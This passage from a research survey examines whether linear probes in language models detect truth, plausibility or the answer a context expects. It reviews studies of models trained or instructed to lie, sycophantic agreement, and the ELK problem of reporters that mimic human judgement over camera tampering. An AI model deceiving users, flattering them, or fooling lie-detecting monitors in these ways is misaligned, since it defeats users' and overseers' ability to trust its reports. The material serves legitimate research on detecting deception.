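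The false claims took hold with no clear difference between documents that cited real institutions, fictional ones or none. A careful speaker would give more weight to a claim from a reliable source and not count copies of a rumour as separate evidence. So agreement with stored text is only a crude guide to what is assertible, even though that text is most of the evidence a model has.

How often a falsehood appears matters more. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training four Qwen2.5 models on texts about 52 well-established facts. When 10% of the texts gave a false answer, the models gave it 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to between 27% and 33% when half the texts were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were. Even with an equal mix, the models gave the false answer less than half the time, presumably because they had already learned the facts. Both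 answers appeared in the same range of styles, from encyclopedia to forum, so style could not indicate which was true. But the study measured which answer the models preferred, and a model can prefer an answer without representing it as true.

A model that learns to give a false answer to direct questions doesn't necessarily use that falsehood in related decisions. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026), eight models trained on 1,000 false documents chose the false answer at least 95.8% of the time when asked directly. But in games where decisions depended on the same fact, they made the choice that fit the falsehood only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on matching truthful documents.

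Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared falsehoods that people once believed, such as that light travels through an "aether", with falsehoods on the same topics that they would have rejected. The direction separating the two groups was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003), so the truth direction doesn't just mark claims that many people have believed at some time. But modern writers reject the aether, so this result separates truth from past consensus but not from the consensus in the corpus.

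In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether versions of OLMo 3 saved during pre-training labelled claims by whether they were true or by whether they sounded true. They gave the models some obviously true and false claims with correct labels, then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. The models repeatedly switched between the two ways of labelling, even while their loss appeared stable. Next-token training evidently puts little pressure on a model to settle on truth. However, astronomy books give the length of Mercury's day, so a model could pass this test by imitating the better-informed texts in its corpus.

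None of these experiments includes a truth that the best sources in the corpus contradicted. A better test would use claims that nearly every expert accepted when developers collected the corpus but that later research overturned. A probe that tracks consensus should score those claims as true, while one that tracks truth should score at least some of them as false. The second result would be possible only if the model had put together evidence that the experts had missed.

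## Do probes find truth or only plausibility?

A probe can make a cruder error than following expert opinion if it measures only how likely a text is. It would still classify familiar truths such as "Paris is in France" correctly, so a better test uses true sentences that are unlikely to appear in text and false ones that are likely to.

### Rival explanations and their controls

A probe fitted to labelled sentences can exploit any property that goes along with the labels, and truth is only one candidate.

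| What the probe might read | Why it could work | A control that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Writers say true things more often than random falsehoods | Test sentences where the true version is the less likely one |
| Wording | Unless a sentence contains "not", it is true when its words belong together, like "Paris" and "France" | Test the same facts with "not" added |
| Topic | Each subject has its own regularities, such as which countries appear in true sentences | Test a subject left out of the probe's training data |
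| Truth | The model has worked out whether the sentence is correct | None; the probe should pass all the tests above |

A probe with thousands of adjustable weights might also create a pattern that isn't in the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* checked this by replacing the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. Probes for statements about animals then had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.58 on new statements, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The pattern therefore comes from the model's training, but this test doesn't show whether it represents truth or plausibility.

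### The first classifiers

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, focused on controlling for topic. They collected 6,084 sentences about six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of the false sentences by borrowing a property from another item, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", so the false sentences used much the same vocabulary as the true ones. They then trained a small neural network on a model's activations for sentences about five of the topics and tested it on the sixth.

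The classifier's average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the model. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% using sentence representations from BERT, an older language model. So the classifier had picked up something that applied across subjects and wasn't obvious from the words.

The evidence on likelihood was less complete. Azaria and Mitchell pointed out that a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length and on how common its words are. To correct for this, they compared the probability of each sentence after "It is true that" with its probability after "It is false that". This comparison classified only 56% of the sentences correctly, so it could not explain the classifier's success. But the classifier could still have used likelihood in some other way.

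### Searching without labels

A probe trained on human labels may learn what people think is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by relying on logic. They gave a model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". Their probe turned the activations into two probabilities, p⁺ that "Yes" is right and p⁻ that "No" is right. These should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0, so the method searches for the direction that minimises

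[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

A probe that assigns a probability of 0.9 to a statement and 0.1 to its negation has a loss of 0.01. Assigning 0.5 to both is consistent but undecided, and gives a loss of 0.25. Assigning 0.9 to both is contradictory, and gives a loss of 1.45. The probe trained to minimize this loss was about 4% more accurate on average than asking the model directly.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this loss does not single out truth. A probe can get the best possible score by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. If the probe sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't, the two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero. In practice, what the search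 finds depends on which property is most prominent in the activations.

The experiments used positive and negative film reviews. When the researchers added the word "Banana" to half of the prompts at random and "Shed" to the rest, the accuracy of the methods without labels fell to chance on the reviews. Many of the resulting probes sorted the prompts by the added word instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert with whom everyone agrees and then gave her opinion, which the researchers had chosen at random. The methods were meant to find what is true, but they found Alice's stated opinion instead of the reviewer's.

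Training a probe on labeled answers would keep it from picking up the random words, because they are unrelated to which answers are right. But the probe could still pick up a property that accompanies truth throughout the training data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* that this may happen to probes trained on one or a few datasets. They found that training on more than 40 datasets helped.

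### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that Azaria and Mitchell's method failed on negated statements. They rebuilt the classifier for a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and it labelled 81% to 83% of scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer. When they negated some of these statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing.

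A classifier that completely ignored "not" would give each negated sentence the same label as the original and be right only about 18% of the time. The actual accuracy was between 18% and chance, so the classifier was probably responding to more than one thing. Adding the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

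*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explained the failure with two directions instead of one. A general truth direction separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not". A polarity-sensitive direction also separates them, but true and false swap sides when the statements are negated. A classifier based on this account distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

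A small example shows why an ordinary probe then fails. Suppose truth moves the activations by a along the general direction and by b along the polarity direction, and that the two directions are perpendicular. Then the four kinds of sentence lie at these points:

- true without "not": (a, b)
- false without "not": (−a, −b)
- true with "not": (a, −b)
- false with "not": (−a, b)

One way to fit a probe is to subtract the average activation for false sentences from the average for true ones. If none of those sentences contain "not", the probe's weights are proportional to (a, b). It then gives a true negated sentence a score proportional to a² − b², and a false one the opposite score. If a is larger than b, true negated sentences still score higher than false ones. If a and b are equal, both score zero and the probe can't separate them, and if b is larger, the false ones score higher.

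Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) report in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that all three cases occur at different depths of the same model. They trained linear probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But from layer 4 to layer 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they ranked the false statement above the true one in nearly every pair. By the middle layers, probes trained on the same data handled "not" correctly.

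The balance between the two directions shifted accordingly. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for the larger share. The polarity and general shares correspond roughly to b² and a² in the example. Early layers seem to represent whether the city and country belong together, and only later layers combine this with "not" to get the truth of the sentence.

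Whether probes work on negated statements also depends on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained probes on plain statements about six subjects and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six subjects for Llama-2-7B, worked on four for Llama-3.1-8B and five for Llama-3.1-70B, and worked on all six for the version of the 70B model trained to follow instructions. The test was lenient, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success. It also used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly balanced, so the choice of layer may have caused some of that model's failures. Layer choice is less likely to explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they used late layers. Their older model or more flexible classifier may have been the cause.

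### Likely but false

Truth and likelihood also differ in negated sentences. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B gives France a higher probability than any other country, even though that makes the sentence false. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) measured how strongly truth correlates with log probability in that model.

| Kind of statement | Correlation between truth and log probability |
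|---|---|
| "The city of ... is in ..." | 0.85 |
| "The Spanish word ... means ..." | 0.95 |
| The city statements with "not" | −0.63 |
| The Spanish statements with "not" | −0.89 |

A probe that detected only likelihood would do well on the top two rows and badly on the bottom two. Marks and Tegmark tested this by training such a probe on 10,000 pieces of text that stated no particular fact, such as catalogue entries and programming questions. Each piece ended with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. The probe was accurate on the Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood nearly coincide, but worse than chance on some datasets where they conflict.

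Probes trained on true and false statements generalised better. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. This is good evidence against topic as an explanation, but weaker evidence against likelihood, because the true translations were also the likely ones. The researchers ran a better test by adding negated city statements to a probe's training data. The probe improved mainly on negated Spanish translations, where the false statements tended to be the more likely ones.

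Likelihood can still affect how clearly a model represents truth. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos, inserting "not", changing the word order or translating them into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar the altered statements were by their *perplexity*, which is higher when a model gives a text's tokens lower probabilities. They also trained new probes on each altered set, so a low score could not simply result from testing a probe on a kind of sentence it wasn't trained on.

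For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements but got worse as perplexity rose. The same pattern appeared in all four model families tested, even on questions the model answered correctly. A badly misspelt sentence may be hard to interpret, but translating a sentence into Spanish doesn't change whether it is true. So a direction that doesn't measure likelihood may still separate true statements from false ones best when the text is familiar.

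Models can encode other properties that likelihood doesn't capture. For example, "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people often make this kind of mistake. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* that a linear probe identified grammatical sentences better than the model's own probabilities did, but was worse at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones. This makes it more credible that next-token training could also leave a model with a separate representation of truth, but doesn't show that this happens.

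### When truth takes several steps

A model can judge "Paris is in France" by recalling a single fact. Poulis and colleagues also used statements that need more than recall, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. The table gives their results at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Counting among five cities | Counting among five cities | 0.82 |
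| Counting among two cities | Counting among five cities | 0.57 |
| Sums with two operations | Sums with three operations | Below 0.65 |

With two cities, a model can check each one separately and doesn't need to count. A probe trained on that task was hardly better than chance on statements that require counting. A linear probe could partly recover the truth of the longer statements, but along a different direction. Arithmetic followed a similar pattern, with good results for a single operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, and much worse results for more than one.

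Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could judge the harder statements when asked. If a model hasn't worked out the answer by the end of the sentence, no probe can find it there, so some low scores may reflect failed arithmetic rather than how the model represents truth. The harder statements were also longer.

A truth direction can also depend on the instructions around the sentence. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the best direction for separating true from false became almost perpendicular to the one without the question. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding a premise before a sentence could change a probe's verdict. The preceding text doesn't change whether Paris is in France, so a probe would have to allow for these shifts to work in every context. But the shifts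 don't show that the model lacks a representation of truth, because it could store the same verdict in different places depending on the task.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

Most probes also have no category for statements the model has no information about. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested probes on statements about invented cities, medicines and words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", using 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. The probes could leave a statement unlabelled when their scores were unclear, but they often confidently labelled these statements true or false.

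Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define a statement φ as true *for a model* if the model's internal knowledge K supports it strongly enough, meaning that P(φ | K) meets some threshold. The statement is false for the model if its negation has enough support, and neither true nor false if both fall short. This definition is closer to assertibility than to truth because it depends on the model's evidence. It also allows for the case from the argument from negation in which a speaker may assert neither a statement nor its negation. A probe with a single scale from false to true handles this case poorly because it treats a lack of support for a statement as support for its negation.

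They therefore trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither" and combined their results. The combined probe distinguished the three groups much better, including on subjects not in its training data. The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, whereas on a single scale they would be.

A probe could simply detect that an invented name like "Staakess" is an unfamiliar string of letters, so these results don't establish that models represent whether they have enough evidence to make a claim. A stricter test would use real but obscure towns, whose names look ordinary and whose locations the model has not learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their invented statements need further validation as stand-ins for what models don't know.

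### True or valid?

A direction that separates true from false sentences might also respond to other ways a claim can be right. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, compared truth with logical validity, which means that an argument's conclusion follows from its premises. They call a conclusion "plausible" when it is factually true, so despite the title, the study doesn't compare truth with what merely sounds right.

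The researchers wrote 1,280 short arguments. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" counts as valid, although its conclusion is false. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct judged validity correctly when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

| Argument | Conclusion true | Conclusion false |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid | 67.5% | 98.0% |

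The model was 35 percentage points more accurate, on average, when the truth of the conclusion matched the validity of the argument. The difference fell to about 10 points when the model reasoned step by step. People are also less accurate when the two don't match.

In the two main models studied, the directions for validity and truth had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For comparison, the similarity between validity and two unrelated distinctions was 0.10 to 0.13 and −0.12 to −0.17. Models whose truth and validity directions were more similar tended to confuse the two more often.

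There is some doubt about what the directions share, because the researchers calculated them from the models' own verdicts, using activations from just before each verdict. "True" and "valid" are both verdicts of approval, so part of the overlap could be a general tendency to approve. The comparisons with unrelated distinctions, such as harmful versus harmless instructions, don't fully rule this out, because there the models had to choose a category rather than agree with a claim. Either way, a truth probe could score a false conclusion too highly when it follows validly from false premises.

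### A model's own answers

All of these probes classify sentences that researchers supplied. A probe that detects errors in a model's own answers would be more useful to users, but it could rely on new shortcuts. If short answers are usually right, for example, the probe can score well by measuring length.

Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove such shortcuts. They added the label "True" or "False" after each answer from three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and their probe had to classify whether the label was correct. They balanced the four combinations of right or wrong answer and right or wrong label, so that neither the answer nor the label was enough on its own.

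Non-linear probes trained on one set of trivia questions had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.74 on a second set and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third. In five of six comparisons, they beat conventional probes trained directly on right and wrong answers, although the two kinds also used activations from different tokens.

Even after the balancing, a non-linear probe can beat chance without any information about correctness by combining answer length with the label. If 70% of short answers are right, a short answer followed by "True" has the right label 70% of the time, and one followed by "False" only 30% of the time. A linear probe can't combine length and label in this way unless the model has already done so, which makes the linear results more informative here. The best linear probe for each model and test had an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.70, which is better than chance but too low to warn of errors reliably.

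### Which explanations remain

For short, uncontroversial statements about things like cities and translations, the controls show that topic alone doesn't explain the probes' results. They show the same for likelihood in the larger Llama 2 models, where researchers tested it most directly. They also largely rule out simple word association, but only in the middle and later layers of the more capable models. Word association fits the results from early layers well, and may fit those from every layer of a weaker model such as Llama-2-7B.

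These conclusions don't yet extend to statements that take several steps to check, use unfamiliar wording or concern things the model has no information about, or to the model's own free-form answers. The controlled tests also only cover models of up to 70 billion parameters, so they don't show how today's leading models behave. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that many probes fail when a model plays a character with false beliefs, and calls for training data in which truth no longer correlates with other concepts.

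The best probes measure more than how likely people are to say a statement. But nearly all the true statements in these tests were also ones that an educated reader would accept, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge about their own tests. The tests therefore can't show that the probes measure more than whether such a reader would accept a statement.

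## What do probes track when the context calls for a falsehood?

Some settings call for a false statement. An actor playing a flat-earther should say that the Earth is flat, and a model asked to lie should say that Paris is in Japan. In most text, the true answer is also the expected one (the one the setting calls for), so a probe fitted to such text could be tracking either. The table shows how two ideal probes would score the same statements.

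| Setting | Statement | Probe for truth | Probe for the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | "Paris is in France" | High | High |
| Ordinary question | "Paris is in Japan" | Low | Low |
| Request to lie | "Paris is in France" | High | Low |
| Request to lie | "Paris is in Japan" | Low | High |

A researcher can tell whether a probe tracks what is true or what is assertible by testing it on requests to lie, where the two kinds of probe give opposite scores. She can't tell from ordinary questions alone, however many examples she collects.

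### One probe, two descriptions

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied this problem with a game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then someone who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with a letter from a code that changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting which letter the model will output.

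With allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same. Labelling the ally trials with one or the other therefore produces identical training data and an identical probe. With rivals, the expected answer is always the opposite of the true bit. Suppose the probe gives scores of 0.2 and 0.6 to two rival trials where the bit is 1, and 0.5 and 0.9 to two where it is 0. A truth probe should score the first two higher, and this one does so in one of the four possible pairs, so its AUROC for truth is 0.25. A probe for the expected answer should score the last two higher, and this one does so in the other three pairs, so its AUROC for the expected answer is 0.75. Any pair that counts against one description counts in favour of the other, so

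AUROC for truth + AUROC for the expected answer = 1.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it deceived rivals on every trial tested. At the last layer, a probe fitted to ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival trials. It ranked those trials almost perfectly in reverse, so its AUROC for the expected answer was 0.994. The true bit could still be decoded from the same activations, since another probe, fitted to both ally and rival trials, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000.

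The comparison was uneven, because the second probe had about 700 training examples and the first about 350. It shows that a linear probe can recover the bit, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The prompt also states the bit, so the successful probe may have detected only a copy of it. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. The stated bit was readable by layer 4, whereas a probe for the inferred bit stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. The delay suggests that the probe for the inferred bit detected something the model had computed. However, none of the models that had to infer the bit deceived rivals reliably, so this version did not reproduce the case where the ally-fitted probe failed most completely.

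A probe fitted to honest answers doesn't always follow the expected answer. In the same Gemma model, the ally-fitted probe read the true bit perfectly at earlier layers and reversed only at later ones. Jayabahu also compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one fitted under the instructions used in the test and the other under different instructions. Both were perfect on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.080 for truth and the other 0.986.

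### Alice and Bob

Depth also mattered in an earlier experiment from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023). The researchers finetuned models to answer correctly if the prompt named Alice and to make systematic mistakes if it named Bob. For Bob, the "correct" sum has a first digit one too high, so the model should call "37 + 15 = 62" true and "37 + 15 = 52" false. They fitted probes on the Alice prompts and tested them on the Bob prompts.

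In the middle layers, the probes mostly still identified the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. When the researchers also fitted the probes only to easy questions and tested them on hard ones, it recovered 75%. Its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe that had learned Bob's answers and 0.87 for one that had learned correct answers from Alice's prompts. In later layers, the probes sometimes matched the model's output instead.

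To apply Bob's rule for sums, a model has to work out the right sum first, so it might represent the truth there only as a step towards the mistake. That doesn't explain the results for judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, where Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not". The best method still recovered 86% of the gap on hard questions in that task, compared with 81% for addition. A more serious limitation is that every model still had to answer correctly for Alice. If developers trained a model to make the same mistakes for everyone, the training would do less to make it work out the right answer.

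In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) used instructions instead of finetuning, telling models to be deceptive and assess statements incorrectly. This cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on simple statements from 97% to 10%, but linear probes could still predict whether the model would output "True" or "False". Long and colleagues infer that the model keeps its factual information and that later layers reverse the answer. However, they fitted a separate probe for each instruction. If a model nearly always outputs the opposite of the truth, a truth probe with its weights reversed predicts the output. Their probes would therefore have succeeded whether the activations encoded the truth or only the answer the model was about to give.

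### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) uses true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. The result covers more than literal truth, because the fiction set counts "Peter Pan can fly" as true even though Peter Pan doesn't exist.

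The probes did much worse on two further datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. The first contained sycophantic answers. The model answered a science question, then answered it again after a user with an impressive biography suggested an answer. Each pair of replies included one where the user suggested the model's original answer and one where the user suggested a different answer, and the model agreed both times. A probe for the expected answer could not separate the two replies, because both agree with the user. A truth probe should usually score the original answer higher, at least on questions the model first answered correctly, but the results were similar when the researchers kept only those questions. A score near chance is therefore what one would expect if the probes followed the expected answer.

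For the second dataset, the researchers wrote "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" before true and false statements. They labelled the false statements as honest, because the user had asked for them, and the true ones as lies. With these labels, a probe that tracked only truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked only the expected answer would have an AUROC near 1. The probes' actual AUROC was about 0.55, which fits neither. They may have tracked both, with the two signals roughly cancelling out, or the prompt may have changed the activations in a way that stopped the probes from tracking either.

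The reverse test gives a clearer result. A probe trained on the second dataset learned to score false statements higher. On ordinary statements, its AUROC was about 0.28, so it ranked the false statement above the true one in about 72% of pairs. The probe had therefore partly learned to track literal falsehood, and this carried over to a setting where nobody had asked for lies.

A probe trained on all the datasets together performed well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions ranging from very general to very specific, and that a probe can miss the general ones if its training data are too narrow. But after the request for dishonesty, the combined probe was trained to give "Paris is in France" a low score and a falsehood a high one. The general direction therefore does not track literal truth, though it could help detect dishonesty as the researchers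 defined it.

Post-training weakened the connection between sycophancy and the other kinds of falsehood. The table gives the AUROC of probes that were trained on all the ordinary kinds of statement except ethics and then tested on sycophantic answers.

| Model | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.59 |

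Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. But two Qwen models showed the same drop only when the researchers constrained the probes' weights more strongly. A weaker connection between two directions also doesn't show why a model agrees with its user.

### The model's own verdict

A probe may also track the model's own judgement of whether an answer is right. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models answer questions about mathematics and film actors several times, and then asked them whether particular answers were correct. In one example, a model answers that 14 × 14 is 197, when it is 196, and then says that this answer is correct.

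Wrong answers that a model endorses and right answers that it rejects help show whether a probe tracks correctness or endorsement. A probe for correctness should rank the right answers higher. Lu fitted probes to right and wrong answers on one of two subjects and tested them on the other. In all eight comparisons, the probes tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. The labels didn't include the model's verdicts, but correct answers are usually the ones a model endorses, so a probe could again fit the training data by tracking either correctness or endorsement. Lu selected questions with both right and wrong attempts and confident verdicts, so the results don't show how often a model's verdicts conflict with correctness in ordinary use.

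Probes can still provide information that a model's stated confidence does not. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared the two on the half of the questions where each model was most confident. On TruthfulQA, 39% of these confident answers were wrong, and the probes distinguished right from wrong better than stated confidence did in every model tested. The median advantage in AUROC was 0.18 for one kind of probe and 0.30 for the other. This is compatible with Lu's finding, because a probe might separate right from wrong among the answers a model endorses and still depend more on endorsement than on correctness when the two conflict.

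### Remarks that should make no difference

Even when nobody asks for a falsehood, the surrounding text can change a probe's score. *Truth-value judgment in language models* tested this with school science questions, such as when New York has its shortest day. In Llama-2-7B, a probe fitted without premises gave an average score of 0.50 to answers that stood alone. The average rose to 0.78 after premises that supported the answer and fell to 0.24 after premises that contradicted it.

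Irrelevant premises also moved the score, typically by 0.90 times as much as relevant ones, and strings of random characters moved it by 1.04 times as much. Including premises in the probe's training data reduced these ratios to 0.58 and 0.52. A relevant premise is evidence, so it can change what a speaker is entitled to assert, even though it doesn't change when New York has its shortest day. Random characters are not evidence, so their effect is a mistake whether the probe is supposed to measure truth or assertibility.

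Training a model to follow instructions may also make it accept more of what a prompt states. In the same study, the later layers of the instruction-trained OLMo-7B responded more strongly to whether the prompt called a premise "correct" or "incorrect" than those of the base model.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how context rotates the truth direction. They instructed models to write one completion supporting a statement and another refuting it, then subtracted the false completion's activations from the true one's. They compared the resulting direction with and without a background passage. The two directions were almost perpendicular in early layers and closer together in the middle layers, but never the same. The angle between them was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned than when it agreed.

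However, the angle doesn't depend on which completion was true. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement would reverse both its direction with the passage and its direction without it, leaving the angle between them unchanged. The results from Adarsh and colleagues therefore show how context changes the difference between supporting a statement and refuting it, which is a difference in what the prompt calls for.

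Large angles can also exaggerate how much two probes differ. Suppose each statement has only two activations, which vary independently, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 0.01. Probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine similarity of (1 − 25)/26, or −0.92, so they point in nearly opposite directions. But both scores depend almost entirely on the first number, and the probes will rank most statements in the same order. Ying and colleagues allow for this by using

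similarity = wₐᵀΣw_b / √(wₐᵀΣwₐ × w_bᵀΣw_b),

where wₐ and w_b are the two sets of weights and Σ records how much the activations vary and how they vary together. In the example, the similarity is 99.75/100.25, or 0.995. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well their probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Probes trained on definitions, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, although the ordinary cosine was close to zero.

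Poulis and colleagues found that a question about correctness turned the truth direction by almost 90°, but also that such instructions could improve transfer to simple factual statements. Testing a probe in a new context is therefore more informative than measuring how far the direction turns.

### The diamond and the camera

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask what to do when people can't check the answers. They imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. Part of it predicts what a camera will show after a complicated series of actions. If those actions include tampering with the camera, the footage may look normal, but the system must represent the tampering in some way to predict the footage accurately.

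The developers want to add a "reporter" that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" A probe is a very simple reporter. They can train the reporter on cases that people can judge, but at least two kinds of reporter would do well on those cases. A *direct translator* converts the system's information about the room into an answer. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the footage to work out what a person would conclude from them.

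The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so correct labels can't distinguish them. Human mistakes make training favour the simulator. If people mislabel 20 of 1,000 cases, the direct translator's answers differ from 20 labels and the simulator's from none.

The simulator's answers may still be assertible. A guard who sees the diamond on a camera that has always been reliable is entitled to say that it is there, just as the owner of the stolen cat was entitled to say that she had a cat at home. If people judge carefully, the human simulator's answers are assertible on their evidence, while the direct translator's are assertible on the system's evidence. The translator's answers can also be false, because the system may be wrong about what happened in the vault. But only the translator would report a theft that the system detected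 and the camera missed.

Jayabahu's solution was to add labelled examples in which the two answers differ. The vault's developers could stage and correctly label some thefts that fool people watching the footage, but they can't do this for methods of tampering that nobody understands. Mallen and colleagues' probes often carried over from easy questions to hard ones, which gives some reason for optimism. However, Bob's answers followed simple false rules, and a probe that ignores those rules might still follow the judgement of a careful person who lacks information.

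Searching for a truth direction without labels might avoid copying human mistakes, but in Mallen and colleagues' tests it did not work well unless the data were selected. Their method, which looks for logically consistent answers, recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when fitted to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when fitted to all the data. A detector for unusual patterns in the probes' scores recognised when Bob was answering, with an AUROC of up to 0.95. However, it does not identify the right answer, and it might also flag honest answers to unfamiliar questions.

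Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss another proposal to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict. A human simulator might report that the diamond is safe whenever the footage looks normal, while a direct translator would sometimes report that it isn't. But a simulator could also earn this reward by using the system's internal state as a source of random numbers. If a person watching some footage would put the chance of theft at 5%, the simulator could report a theft in a random 5% of such cases. Its answers would then vary independently of whether the diamond was there.

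## Does the model use the truth it represents?

The vault's developers want to read out what their system has detected, whether or not the system acts on it, and probes serve the same limited purpose. A model's activations could contain information about truth that has no effect on what the model does, just as the wear on a doorstep records how many people have crossed it without affecting how the door works.

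If a probe separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Japan", people can *decode* the truth of these statements from the model's activations. The claim that the model *uses* what the probe reads is stronger, because it means that changing it would change the output. The claim that the model *believes* that Paris is in France is stronger still, because a belief has to guide many kinds of response and fit with other beliefs.

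### Four standards for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for treating a representation inside a model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the decoded verdicts to be mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer, and probes meet this standard for simple facts. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training text, which is close to requiring that they be assertible. They grant that this might be more appealing philosophically, since someone who controls the text could trick a model into terrible beliefs. They chose truth partly because reasonableness is harder to test, and partly because they think true beliefs explain a model's success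 better than merely reasonable ones.

They also suggest adding claims such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way", about which no model could reasonably have a firm belief. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad ran a similar test with invented towns and medicines, and ordinary probes did badly on it.

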